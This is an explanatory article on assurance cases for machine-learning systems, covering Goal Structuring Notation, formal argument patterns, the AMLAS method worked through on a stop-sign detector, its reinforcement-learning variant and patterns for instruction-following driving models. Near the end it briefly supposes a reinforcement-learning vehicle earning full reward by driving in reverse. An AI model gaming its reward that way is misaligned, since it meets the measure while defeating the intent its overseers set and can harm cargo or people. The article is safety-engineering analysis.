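# Assurance cases for machine-learning systems: argument patterns for safety, cybersecurity and ethics

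## What an assurance case is and why learned components need new argument patterns

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a particular property in a particular setting. If the property is safety, engineers call the document a safety case; security and ethics cases have the same structure. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards and regulations require safety cases.

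The people who build the system usually write the case. Independent assessors and certification authorities, whose job is to be sceptical, read it before deciding whether the system may go into service. In the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), the case argues that the system "will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment". The environment matters because a drug pump that is safe on a hospital ward, with trained nurses around it, may be unsafe in a patient's bedroom.

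### Drawing the argument

The most widely used notation for assurance cases is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. It has six main symbols. A rectangle holds a goal, GSN's word for a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that links a claim to the smaller claims beneath it. A circle holds a solution, which is a pointer to a piece of evidence. Context goes in a rounded box, and assumptions and justifications go in ovals marked A and J. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by", and arrows with hollow heads mean "in the context of".

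Here is a much too short safety case for the software of an infusion pump, the bedside machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein:

| Node | Symbol | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The pump's software is acceptably safe | (top) |
| C1 | Context | Hospital ward, trained nurses | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue over each hazard in turn | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | The hazard analysis found every credible hazard | S1 |
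| G2 | Goal | The software never exceeds the dose rate the nurse has set | S1 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Report of the dose-limit tests | G2 |
| G3 | Goal | The software stops the pump when air enters the line | S1 |

G3 has nothing under it yet. In GSN, a small hollow diamond marks such a goal as "undeveloped" so that readers don't mistake it for a finished branch. The author could also attach a justification to S1 to explain why the argument goes hazard by hazard.

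A sceptical assessor would probably challenge A1. If the analysis missed a hazard, such as a nurse entering the dose in the wrong unit, every box in the diagram could be in order and the pump could still kill someone. SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) takes its review criteria from the GSN standard. Under these criteria, a reviewer first checks whether the links between claims and evidence are clear and whether the structure has errors, such as an unsupported claim. The reviewer then considers the harder question of whether the argument as a whole is sufficient.

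The main alternative notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), whose diagrams consist of those three elements. The pump case would need little change to be written in CAE.

### Argument patterns

Someone writing a safety case for a hospital ventilator would end up drawing much the same tree. Tim Kelly of York introduced argument patterns in the late 1990s to save that labour. An argument pattern is a template of an argument with placeholders where the details of one system should go, and instantiation is the work of filling them in. Taking the pump out of the pump case leaves something like this:

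- G1: {system} is acceptably safe.
- C1: {operating context}.
- S1: Argue over each hazard in turn.
- G2: The risk from {hazard} is acceptably low. *(One copy for each hazard.)*
- Beneath G2, one of two: Sn1, {test report}, or Sn2, {formal proof}.

GSN has extra symbols for this. Curly brackets hold the placeholders, and a small triangle marks each box that contains them. A solid ball on an arrow stands for multiplicity, meaning the branch below may appear several times. A solid diamond stands for a choice between branches.

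Denney and Pai (2015), in *Safety Case Patterns*, turned these drawing conventions into mathematics. In their definition a pattern is a tuple

P = ⟨N, l, p, m, c, →⟩

and each part corresponds to something visible in the diagram:

- N is the set of nodes.
- → is the set of links. Each link leaves one node and reaches one or more others; several targets on the same link are alternatives.
- l labels each node with its type, its text, its metadata and its status (whether it still needs developing or instantiating).
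- p gives a node's placeholder a name and a type, so that a slot for a hazard will not accept a test report.
- m gives a lowest and highest number of copies for the branch at the end of a link.
- c gives a lowest and highest number of alternatives that the author must pick.

In the small pattern above, p(G2) is the pair (h, hazard), m on the link from S1 to G2 is one or more, and c on the link beneath G2 is 1..1. Structural rules also apply. For example, only goals and strategies can have outgoing links, and a goal must connect to its sub-goals through a strategy. Denney and Pai acknowledge that practitioners often break the second rule.

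To instantiate a pattern, the author fills placeholders with values of the right type, picks among alternatives, and copies branches the permitted number of times. Patterns, unlike ordinary arguments, may also contain loops, which the author unrolls. A pattern's meaning is the set of all finished arguments that these steps can produce. These definitions are precise enough that a program can carry out the steps, and AdvoCATE, a tool developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, can fill a pattern automatically from a table of data.

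Try it on a component that reads road signs for a self-driving car, which is the worked example in Paterson and colleagues. Two of the hazards they describe are that the reader misses a stop sign and that it confuses a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one. Copy the branch under S1 twice, fill the slots, choose test reports both times, and out comes:

- G1: The sign reader is acceptably safe.
- C1: Public roads, daylight.
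- S1: Argue over each hazard in turn.
- G2a: The risk from missing a stop sign is acceptably low. Sn1a: stop-sign test report.
- G2b: The risk from confusing speed limits is acceptably low. Sn1b: speed-sign test report.

Denney and Pai take "many" to mean zero or more, whereas in the 2021 GSN standard an unlabelled ball means one or more. If zero is allowed, an author who lists no hazards gets a formally complete argument whose top claim has no support.

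People can fill in an argument pattern with material it does not suit, and Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. For that reason, under the GSN standard, the pattern's author should provide a diagram and also write down when the pattern applies, what assumptions it depends on and what work remains after someone has used it.

### What learning from data changes

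The sign-reader argument is structured correctly, but its strength depends on those two test reports, which have to support more of the argument than the pump's did.

An engineer wrote the pump's dose limit into its code, and an assessor can find the lines. Aviation formally requires this traceability under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that each requirement must trace to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the results. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) describes the reverse rule that every line of code must be justified by a requirement, which keeps out code that does things nobody asked for.

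The developers of the sign reader collect labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) instead of specifying what a stop sign looks like in the rain. Each x is an image and each y is its correct label. The developers assume that some unknown function f maps images to labels, but they can't write f by hand because a single high-definition video frame contains more than six million numbers. Training instead adjusts the parameters of a model h until h approximates f closely enough on the examples. Paterson and colleagues describe this change as replacing detailed software specifications with representative data sets.

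The network's code can still trace to requirements, but most of it is arithmetic that would look the same if the network had learned to recognise cats instead of signs. Its ability to read signs comes from the weights, the numbers that training produced. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace manufacturers, note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret the weights or link them directly to requirements. They add that structural coverage, the usual measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised, stops being informative because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test case can score 100%.

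*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the gap as the fact that a network's behaviour is not a direct function of its requirements specification. It also points to non-deterministic output, but that seems to be the wrong diagnosis for the networks aviation is considering, which stay fixed after training and, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, respond consistently to similar inputs. A frozen sign reader will generally misread the same image in the same way every time, but nobody can work out from the requirements which images it will misread.

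Safety requirements for a learned component can still be partly traced to requirements on the whole system. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts with the requirement that a car stay inside the safe drivable area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this it derives a limit for the perception system, whose sideways position error may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive video frames. From that limit it derives thresholds for the network that detects lane markings, including a recall (the share of real markings it finds) above 0.910 and a precision (the share of its detections that are real) above 0.995. A conventional requirement would be that the detector output the lane positions whenever markings are visible. A network that gets some fraction wrong cannot meet that, so the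 paper instead sets thresholds for its performance on a data set.

Parts of the chain rest on judgement. Their model of how errors build up over successive frames gave a minimum overall accuracy of 0.973, but they settled on 0.889 after considering validation results and other safeguards in the design. The chain also stops at the thresholds, with no step connecting "recall above 0.910" to any particular weight.

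Regulators have responded partly by asking developers to trace other things. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants a documented path from the raw data, through each training run, to the exact model on the aircraft. An investigator can use that path to find out where a bad model came from, but not to predict what the model will do with an untested image. There is also no finished aviation standard for machine learning yet. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, lists its machine-learning document, ED-324, as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

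An argument pattern for an ML component, whose behaviour comes from data rather than written rules, therefore needs claims that the pump's pattern does not need. These are that the data resemble the operating context, that the labels are right, and that good results on the test set will carry over to the road. AMLAS, the method Paterson and colleagues present, supplies safety patterns for each stage of the argument.

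### Requirements that move

Odu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns*, describe systems with ML components as having "evolving requirements" and give cybersecurity and ethics as examples. They mostly mean that developers must now argue for additional properties. For instance, people can see little of how these components reach decisions, so questions about fairness and explanation now come up alongside safety.

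But requirements of this sort can also change while the system stays the same. If a security case claims that a model withstands all known attacks, that claim can become false when new attacks are discovered, even if no one has changed the model. Ethical requirements can change because a legislature adds a group that the system must not disadvantage, or because the owner starts using the system in a country with different expectations about consent.

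The system itself usually changes over time, too. *E-LENS* (2025), which presents an approach to ethics assurance that starts from users' requirements, calls for updating the case continuously because developers of ML systems keep revising their data, which changes performance. A pattern for security or ethics therefore has to let its author reopen a claim, which is seldom necessary for the pump's dose limit.

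### How much of this exists

Odu and colleagues mapped research on argument patterns as a whole. They searched five databases, followed citation links from the results, and kept 92 peer-reviewed studies from January 2003 to October 2023. Of the studies' 224 keywords, 45 occurred at least twice. They used software to group these 45 by how often they appeared together, and one group contained "machine learning", "artificial intelligence", "assurance", "safety" and "ethics". In their timeline of themes, security appears around 2011–2015, while machine learning, ethics and cybersecurity stand out only in 2019–2023. They conclude that new patterns are emerging for ML-enabled systems with requirements such as cybersecurity and ethics.

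That seems right as a description of what people have started writing about, but the evidence is thinner than it sounds. A keyword needed only two occurrences to appear on the map. Odu and colleagues refer to "few studies" on ethics and cite two. Of the 92 titles in their appendix, three mention ethics, eight concern the safety or interpretability of learned components, and none pairs machine learning with security. Judging by their titles, the security papers cover medical devices, software in general and catalogues of security controls, so "machine learning" and "cybersecurity" seem to have become prominent in the same few years but in different papers.

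Their search excluded technical reports and papers shorter than four pages, so it may have missed some early work. Researchers have also published more patterns since the search ended. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) addresses cars that run on vision-language-action models, which take in images and language and produce driving actions. It also lists PRAISE, a method for ethics assurance, among recent developments.

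These bibliometric counts don't show whether the patterns work. Researchers might test that by giving assessors cases written with and without a pattern and comparing the flaws they find, or by following the systems into service. The field has neglected such evidence before. Odu and colleagues describe a 2015 survey in which Patrick Graydon examined twenty studies that proposed formal assurance arguments and found that many speculated about the benefits of formality without offering concrete proof of them.

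## Arguing that a trained model meets its safety requirements

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a set of safety patterns for ML components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021 in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson and colleagues later revised it and worked through the example of a detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car.

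### Where AMLAS came from

The York group's first pattern, from 2019, was for a model that helps doctors diagnose retinal diseases. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) generalised it. The general pattern has a single claim, that the model satisfies its safety requirements in the defined operating context. It links this claim to the requirements, the model, the development data, the test data, the verification results and a description of the environment.

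Each of these six items carries an assurance claim point, a mark showing that a separate argument must justify confidence in it. All six arguments follow the same template, in which the writer lists the qualities the item should have, then the activities that produced each quality, then the evidence. For the model, the qualities are good performance, robustness and interpretability. One sample requirement is that a camera-based classifier stay at least 98% accurate with a scratch of up to 1 mm on the lens. The evidence would be training images with artificial scratches and test images taken in a laboratory with a physically scratched lens.

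Picardi and colleagues left most of the work on deployment for later. AMLAS added that work and a stage that links the machine-learning component to the hazards of the whole system.

*A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Wozniak, Cârlan et al., 2020), from the Munich research institute fortiss, starts from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which does not address machine learning. It presents a pattern for arguing that an ML component correctly implements its safety requirements, and tries it on a system that avoids pedestrians. The paper cites both York papers. The fortiss pattern is part of a larger method for generating automotive safety cases, so it is connected from the start to an argument about the vehicle. AMLAS is meant for any industry and takes the system's safety requirements as given, but it specifies in much more detail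 what evidence developers should produce and when.

AMLAS has six stages, each with its own pattern:

| Stage | What goes in | What the pattern claims | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | The component satisfies its share of the safety requirements in the defined environment | The arguments from the later stages |
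| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | The ML requirements are a valid translation of them, and the model satisfies the ML requirements | Expert review, simulation |
| 3. Data | ML requirements | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Justification of the data requirements, checks of the data against them |
| 4. Learning | ML requirements, development data, internal test data | The development of the model is sufficient | Internal test results, development log |
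| 5. Verification | The model, ML requirements, verification data | The model satisfies each ML requirement | Independent tests, formal proofs |
| 6. Deployment | The model, its hardware and software, a log of assumptions | The component still satisfies its safety requirements inside the real system | Platform checks, integration tests |

Developers are supposed to work through the stages while they build the model, and to return to earlier stages when something fails. If they find during verification that the model performs poorly in fog, for example, they may need new robustness requirements (stage 2) and more foggy images (stage 3).

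### What the car needs from the detector

During scoping, engineers first decide how many stop signs the car can acceptably miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, because a miss could put the car into a junction at speed. They then need to know how many stop signs the car will pass in that distance, how many video frames it gets of each one, how it combines the frames, and how much room it needs to brake on a bad road.

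From this sort of analysis Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements for the detector:

- SR1: it correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

None of these mentions machine learning. They would apply equally to a detector that somebody had programmed by hand.

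The numbers are illustrative, and the paper doesn't show the calculations behind them. A rough estimate suggests that those calculations matter a lot. A car at 30 mph covers 80 metres in about six seconds, during which a camera at 30 frames a second takes about 180 pictures. A 5% miss rate means nine missed pictures. If those are scattered at random, the car still has 171 chances to detect the sign and will surely stop.

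A detector's mistakes are rarely scattered at random. Suppose it detects 19 of 20 stop signs in every frame but always misses the twentieth because a branch hangs across it. Its detection rate over all the frames is still 95%. This detector fails SR1 if the requirement applies to each sign. If SR1 applies only to the average over frames, the detector passes, and the car drives through one stop sign in twenty. SR2 has the same weakness. At 30 frames a second, a 1% error rate allows false stop signs in about 18 frames a minute. Isolated errors are easy to filter out, but 18 in a row make a phantom sign that lasts more than half a second, possibly long enough for the car to brake on a motorway.

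The scoping pattern includes the assumption that the safety process for the whole car has identified requirements SR1 to SR3 correctly. Hawkins and colleagues say that the safety case for the car must support this assumption with its own argument and evidence. Someone who read only the AMLAS part of the case could find it complete and still not know whether 95% is enough.

### One metric for three requirements

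Developers can't train a network on SR1 to SR3 as they stand, because an object detector outputs boxes on the image, each with a label and a confidence score, rather than metres or risks. In Stage 2, they therefore translate the component's requirements into ML requirements. AMLAS requires at least one of these to cover performance and one to cover robustness. The pattern includes two separate claims, that the translation is valid and that the model satisfies the translated requirements.

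The performance requirement for the stop-sign detector, MLR1, is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is the usual metric for object detectors, and it takes a few steps to calculate.

A predicted box first has to count as right or wrong. The test is its overlap with the box that a human labeller drew:

IoU = (area where the two boxes overlap) / (total area the two boxes cover)

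IoU stands for intersection over union. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't touch, and a common cut-off for a correct detection is 0.5. Next, the tester ranks all the predictions from most to least confident and works down the list. At each point, the tester works out the recall r and the precision p of the predictions so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

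AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Mean average precision is the mean of the average precision over all object classes. When stop signs are the only class, the two are equal.

The score reflects missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes, which is why Paterson and colleagues say that it combines a weighted assessment of all three safety requirements. But a model can score 0.90 or better and still violate any of them.

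A detector can pass MLR1 and still miss too many signs to meet SR1. Suppose each of 1,000 frames contains one stop sign, and a detector finds 900 of the signs, never finds the other 100 and makes no false reports. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9, the highest it reaches, so the area under its precision-recall curve is 0.90 and it passes MLR1. But it has detected signs in only 90% of frames, and SR1 requires 95%.

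*False signs.* Another detector finds all 1,000 signs with confidence above 0.8. It also reports 100 signs that don't exist, each in a different frame, with confidence 0.6. Every real sign ranks above every false one, so its average precision is a perfect 1.0. If the car acts on any detection above 0.5, it gets a false stop sign in 10% of frames, ten times the limit in SR2. Having the car ignore detections below 0.7 could fix this, but MLR1 doesn't require a confidence threshold.

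*Misplaced signs.* IoU compares areas in the image, and SR3 is about metres on the road. Sideways the two agree fairly well. A box that has slipped sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5, and for a sign 75 cm wide that is an error of only 25 cm. Distance is much harder. On a high-definition camera with a 60-degree view, the same sign at 80 metres is about 16 pixels wide. If the car judges distance from the apparent size of the sign, a box one pixel too small in each direction puts the sign more than five metres too far away. The IoU of that box is still about 0.88. (A car that gets its distances from another sensor would avoid the problem, but then SR3 is partly a requirement on that sensor.)

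The paper does have developers check the last point, by calculating distances from the development images and showing "that an IOU that violates the mAP also violates the distance requirement SR3". This would establish only that MLR1 is no stricter than it has to be, since every box that fails the metric also violates the distance requirement. A safety case needs the converse, that every box that violates the distance requirement also fails the metric, and the box that was one pixel too small is a counterexample to that.

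Raising the required average precision to 0.95 would help only a little. Average precision can never exceed the highest recall on the precision-recall curve, so a score of 0.95 guarantees that at least 95% of the signs appear somewhere in the output, but some may appear with such low confidence that the car ignores them. A better translation of the safety requirement would set limits for recall for each sign, false reports per frame, and position error in metres, all measured at the confidence threshold the car uses. Shahbeigi and colleagues' lane detector, which has separate limits for recall and precision, is closer to this.

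Hawkins and colleagues warned in AMLAS in 2021 that relying too much on a single measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. They also pointed out that errors of the same kind can differ in danger. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 matters more than misreading it as 30. The 2025 paper repeats that a single value is rarely enough, but uses one in its example. It does return to SR1 and SR2 in stage 4, to choose between candidate models, and to all three requirements in stage 6. But the formal chain of claims runs through MLR1, and an assessor who found MLR1 satisfied would have no grounds yet to believe that SR1, SR2 or SR3 was satisfied.

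### 1,728 kinds of stop sign

The robustness requirement, MLR2, says that the detector must keep its 0.90 across the conditions it will meet on the road. Domain experts choose the conditions, and Paterson and colleagues suggest these:

| Feature | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0°, 30°, 60° | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
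| Obscured part of the sign | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Some probably never occur, and the data requirement that follows from the table covers only "viable" ones. But each combination needs more than one image, because a single image isn't enough to measure a score of 0.90. At 100 images per combination, stop signs alone would need 172,800. Another requirement is to have equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code. For a system with 43 kinds of sign, the number in an older example from Hawkins and colleagues, the total would be more than seven million images.

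Driving around with a camera won't fill the table evenly either. If heavy rain, darkness and a half-hidden sign each appear in 5% of images, independently, then one image in 8,000 has all three. Filling the table requires 48 such images, one for each combination of fog, glare and damage settings.

The older Hawkins example had the same difficulty. Its 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction gave 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues concede that completeness is impossible for most practical systems. They want developers to list the gaps (for example, no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning) and explain why each one doesn't matter. That seems sensible, but the explanations will be hard to give when nobody has observed how the network behaves in those gaps.

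The table could also be incomplete. The weather in the 2021 example included light and heavy snow, but the 2025 table has no snow, although it is for British roads. AMLAS requires a justification for the choice of features, and a missing row is easier to overlook than a missing image because counting the data won't reveal it. The levels also need justifying, because the table jumps from 10% to 50%, and a detector might cope with a sign that is 10% hidden but fail at 30%.

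### Four properties of data

The four data properties in AMLAS are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The stage 3 pattern has two main claims, that the requirements written for these properties would make an adequate model possible and that the data meet those requirements. It doesn't include a claim that good data guarantee a safe model, and Hawkins and colleagues say explicitly that no such claim is possible.

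*Relevance* is how closely the data match the conditions of use. In the stop-sign example, the developers openly acknowledge two mismatches. The images come from a different camera from the one on the car, which the developers defend by arguing that the resolution is identical and the performance comparable. The images are also from Germany, while the car is for the UK, so the developers search for and remove images of signs that don't exist in Britain.

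Removing the foreign signs is an incomplete answer because it deals only with images that someone can recognise as foreign. German and British stop signs look much alike, so the signs themselves may be suitable, but Germans drive on the right and most of their signs stand on that side of the road. A network trained on these images could therefore learn to expect British stop signs on the wrong side of the picture. Mirroring the images would reverse the lettering. Speed limits are a worse problem, since a red ring around the number 50 means kilometres an hour in Germany and miles an hour in Britain.

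*Accuracy* is about whether the data, especially the labels, are correct. For the stop signs, every box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. The evidence is that the labellers had training and that someone checked a random sample of their work. Hawkins and colleagues give a medical example of why labels matter. Three retina specialists labelled a set of scans by majority vote, then settled their disagreements by discussion, which produced a second set of labels. Switching to the second set cut the same model's errors by 30%. A safety case built on the first labels would have contained the wrong error rate, and further testing on those labels would not have corrected it.

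*Balance* concerns the number of samples of each kind. Some classes in the stop-sign data were too small, including warning signs for particular animals, so the developers merged the animal signs into one class. They also removed some speed-limit signs because there were too many. Merging is harmless if the car would slow down for both deer and cows, but it meets the requirement by changing what the detector can report, without adding pictures of either sign.

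A dataset with equally sized classes can still be unbalanced in other ways. DeepMind reported excellent accuracy for its model for predicting acute kidney failure, but Hawkins and colleagues note that 93.6% of the patients in the training data were men. A balance requirement should specify the features that matter for safety. For pedestrian detection, Picardi and colleagues suggest requiring enough examples of people pushing bicycles, because earlier systems had failed on them.

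To check the data for completeness, the developers counted the images feature by feature. They found too few with heavy rain and added synthetic ones, so they have to argue that synthetic rain is close enough to real rain. Counting each feature separately wouldn't necessarily reveal a missing combination, such as rain with glare on a damaged sign.

There are three data sets. The developers build the model on the development data and compare versions of it on the internal test data. A separate team assembles the verification data and keeps it hidden until the developers have finished. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers who know about a failing image can always find a model that gets that image right, but the model may still fail on every other image of the same sort.

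### Choosing a model and trying to break it

The argument in Stage 4 is that the developers trained the model sensibly. One branch of its pattern covers the results on the internal test data, and another covers the choice of model type, parameters and development process. The evidence for all these choices is a development log.

In the example, the developers pick YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, because it has worked in self-driving before. They save time by starting from a network that already does a similar job on an autonomous truck. They also use mix-up, which blends pairs of training images so that the network generalises better. Then they train many candidates and choose one with a good trade-off between missed signs and false detections.

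The log is fairly weak evidence. An entry such as "this model has worked on similar roads" records why the developers expected success, and an assessor can only judge whether that expectation was reasonable. For instance, a truck's camera probably sits higher than a car's, so its pictures of signs differ, and retraining may or may not remove what the network learned from them. Picking the best of many candidates can also inflate the chosen model's test score. If 50 models are equally good, one will score highest on the internal test data by luck, and the developers will choose it. Its score will probably drop on fresh images.

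In Stage 5, the verification team tests the detector on new images, looking for realistic ways to make it fail. The team's data therefore don't have to be balanced or complete, and should contain far more hard cases than a balanced dataset would. For the stop signs, the team collects images at the extremes of the table and adds combinations of conditions that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where no suitable photographs exist, it edits other photographs. The pattern includes claims that the verification team was independent, that the test platform resembles the real one, that the model passed, and that the data were good enough to test the "intent" of the requirement. A careful reviewer could still catch the problem with MLR1 when checking that last claim.

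Fog gets special attention. Paterson and colleagues suggest DeepCert, a tool that applies a mathematical model of fog to the images, with a parameter ε for its thickness. Their illustrative plot has the detector's score falling below 0.90 once ε passes 0.5. If the car will never meet fog that thick, they say, the developers can argue that the robustness requirement holds. Somebody then has to work out what ε = 0.5 means in metres of visibility, and whether the simulated fog hides signs in the way real fog does. (How far such tests and proofs can reach is a subject of its own.)

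The requirements also don't match the stated aim, which is to show that the detector is no worse at spotting stop signs in fog than a highly competent human driver. Neither MLR1 nor MLR2 mentions human drivers, so the detector could meet both and still be worse than a person in the same fog. Supporting the aim would require testing people and the detector on the same foggy scenes and comparing the results.

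### Putting the model in the car

The computer in a car is usually smaller than the one that trained the model. In the example, the developers trained with the software library TensorFlow but have to deploy with TensorFlow Lite, which stores the network's weights at lower precision. This changes the weights slightly, so the detector in the car isn't quite the one the verification team tested. The developers therefore rerun the verification on the car's hardware.

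The claim in the stage 6 pattern is that the deployed component satisfies SR1 to SR3, the original requirements in metres and frames. Rerunning a test of average precision can't establish that, for the reasons above, so the integration tests have to measure missed signs, false signs and positions directly. This may be the best place in AMLAS to correct a bad translation made in stage 2, although it comes very late and an expensive model may then need retraining.

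Deployment also rests on assumptions about sensors, software and the kinds of image the car will see. Developers log these assumptions, and the pattern includes a claim that someone will notice and deal with any that stop holding. AMLAS calls for monitoring while the component runs, with a fallback such as another component or a more cautious driving mode. Monitoring a detector against SR1 is hard because a car on the road has no labels for its images, so it can't count the stop signs it has missed. It can check whether current images resemble the training data, which gives useful but indirect evidence about whether the detector still meets SR1.

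Slower monitoring, by people, looks for changes in the hazards themselves. An application of AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, which is in clinical trials and in use, turned up one that the design team had not foreseen. The system could correctly report cancer and mark too little of the tissue as cancerous. This sent the team back to the hazard analysis in stage 1. It is a real instance of the opening assumption, that the system safety process has found the right requirements, turning out to be false after deployment. (Developers also repeat stage 6 whenever they update the model.)

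### Where people have used it

AMLAS has been used in several industries. One team applied it to the AI Clinician, which recommends sepsis patients' doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. A group from outside York used it for a car's emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. The York researchers applied all six stages to a wildfire alert system and based their argument on two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. AMLAS has also contributed to guidance from the UK's defence laboratory and the English health service, and to ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles.

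Paterson and colleagues say the early stages were the hard part of the sepsis work. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what unsafe treatment was before they could say how a model might contribute to it. The braking team likewise found that context and requirements mattered most, and had to repeat stages. Paterson and colleagues conclude that people tend to ask whether the technology is safe when they should ask about the system around it. AMLAS covers only the component, so they recommend using it with guidance for whole systems, such as their group's SACE or the automotive standard ISO 21448.

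These projects show that competent teams can complete the process, but not that the resulting systems are safer. Paterson and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual, with an illustrative example, and expect their current case studies to yield qualitative insights. They also list open questions, including how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements and how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds. Their stop-sign example suggests that the question about metrics is more urgent.

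### When there is no data set

AMLAS is for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and then stays fixed. The AI Clinician instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives rewards and gradually settles on a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. It has no set of labelled examples, so much of stage 3 doesn't apply to it.

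*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The main change is that stage 3 produces separate plans for training, the developers' tests and independent verification, instead of a data set for each. The four properties here apply to the experiences the agent will have. A simulator must reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and give the agent the kind of input its real sensors will provide (relevance). The training plan must make the agent explore widely and revisit situations where needed (balance).

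They demonstrate it on a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. An obstacle and several unsafe zones are in its way. The vehicle must reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend at most 20 timesteps in unsafe zones and collide in at most 10% of missions. The reward is progress towards the goal, minus 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and minus 10 for a collision.

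The developers ran 1,000 random missions. The verification team then ran 500 more, plus 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also built a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle from another 5,000 runs and analysed it with PRISM, a program for checking such models.

| | Requirement | Developers' test | Random verification | Starting near the obstacle | PRISM model |
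|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collisions | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed every test except those near the obstacle, where it missed two requirements, and Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should go back to stage 3. The random missions had shown no sign of this problem, which is a good reason to have an independent team look for failures.

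The 57.6% is 144 missions out of 250, six short of the 150 needed to pass. Chance alone could explain the shortfall, since a count like that typically varies by about eight. The developers' own test passed just as narrowly, with 602 missions out of 1,000. The result for time in unsafe zones is more worrying. The requirement is that the vehicle will not be in one for longer than 20 timesteps, which seems to be a limit on every mission, but the tests compare that limit with an average. A vehicle that spent no time there in half its missions and 31 timesteps in the other half would average 15.5 and pass.

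In the formal part of the paper, the definitions use code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but the properties listed for checking swap them. As printed, the first property requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, since the results make sense only with the codes as defined. But the AMLAS verification pattern calls for a justification that the formal properties represent the requirement, which ought to catch this sort of error.

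Reinforcement learning also blurs the stages. Developers design the reward in stage 4, but it determines which situations the agent explores, and therefore its data in stage 3. Agents can also earn reward in ways nobody intended. Imrie and colleagues imagine their vehicle learning to drive everywhere in reverse, which would earn full reward but might tip out the cargo. They advise verifying against measures other than the reward. Their vehicle has existed only in simulation, so they have not yet tested the step from simulator to real machine, where relevance and accuracy would be hardest to argue. They plan to repeat the study with a physical robot.

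### Cars that take instructions

The stop-sign detector has one right answer for each image, but a car that runs on a vision-language-action (VLA) model and takes instructions from its passengers does not. The instruction "reverse" is fine in an empty car park but dangerous when a pedestrian is behind the car. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* offers argument patterns for such systems and tries them out on SimLingo, a VLA driving model.

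Its method, RAISE, begins with the hazard analysis that carmakers already use. The analyst lists what the system is supposed to do, then asks what would happen if each function failed in nine ordinary situations, including crossing an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. RAISE adds "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. It derives two argument patterns from the hazards and safe events. The analyst uses the Reject Instruction pattern to argue, situation by situation, that the car refuses dangerous instructions, and the Accept Adequate Instructions pattern to argue that it follows suitable ones.

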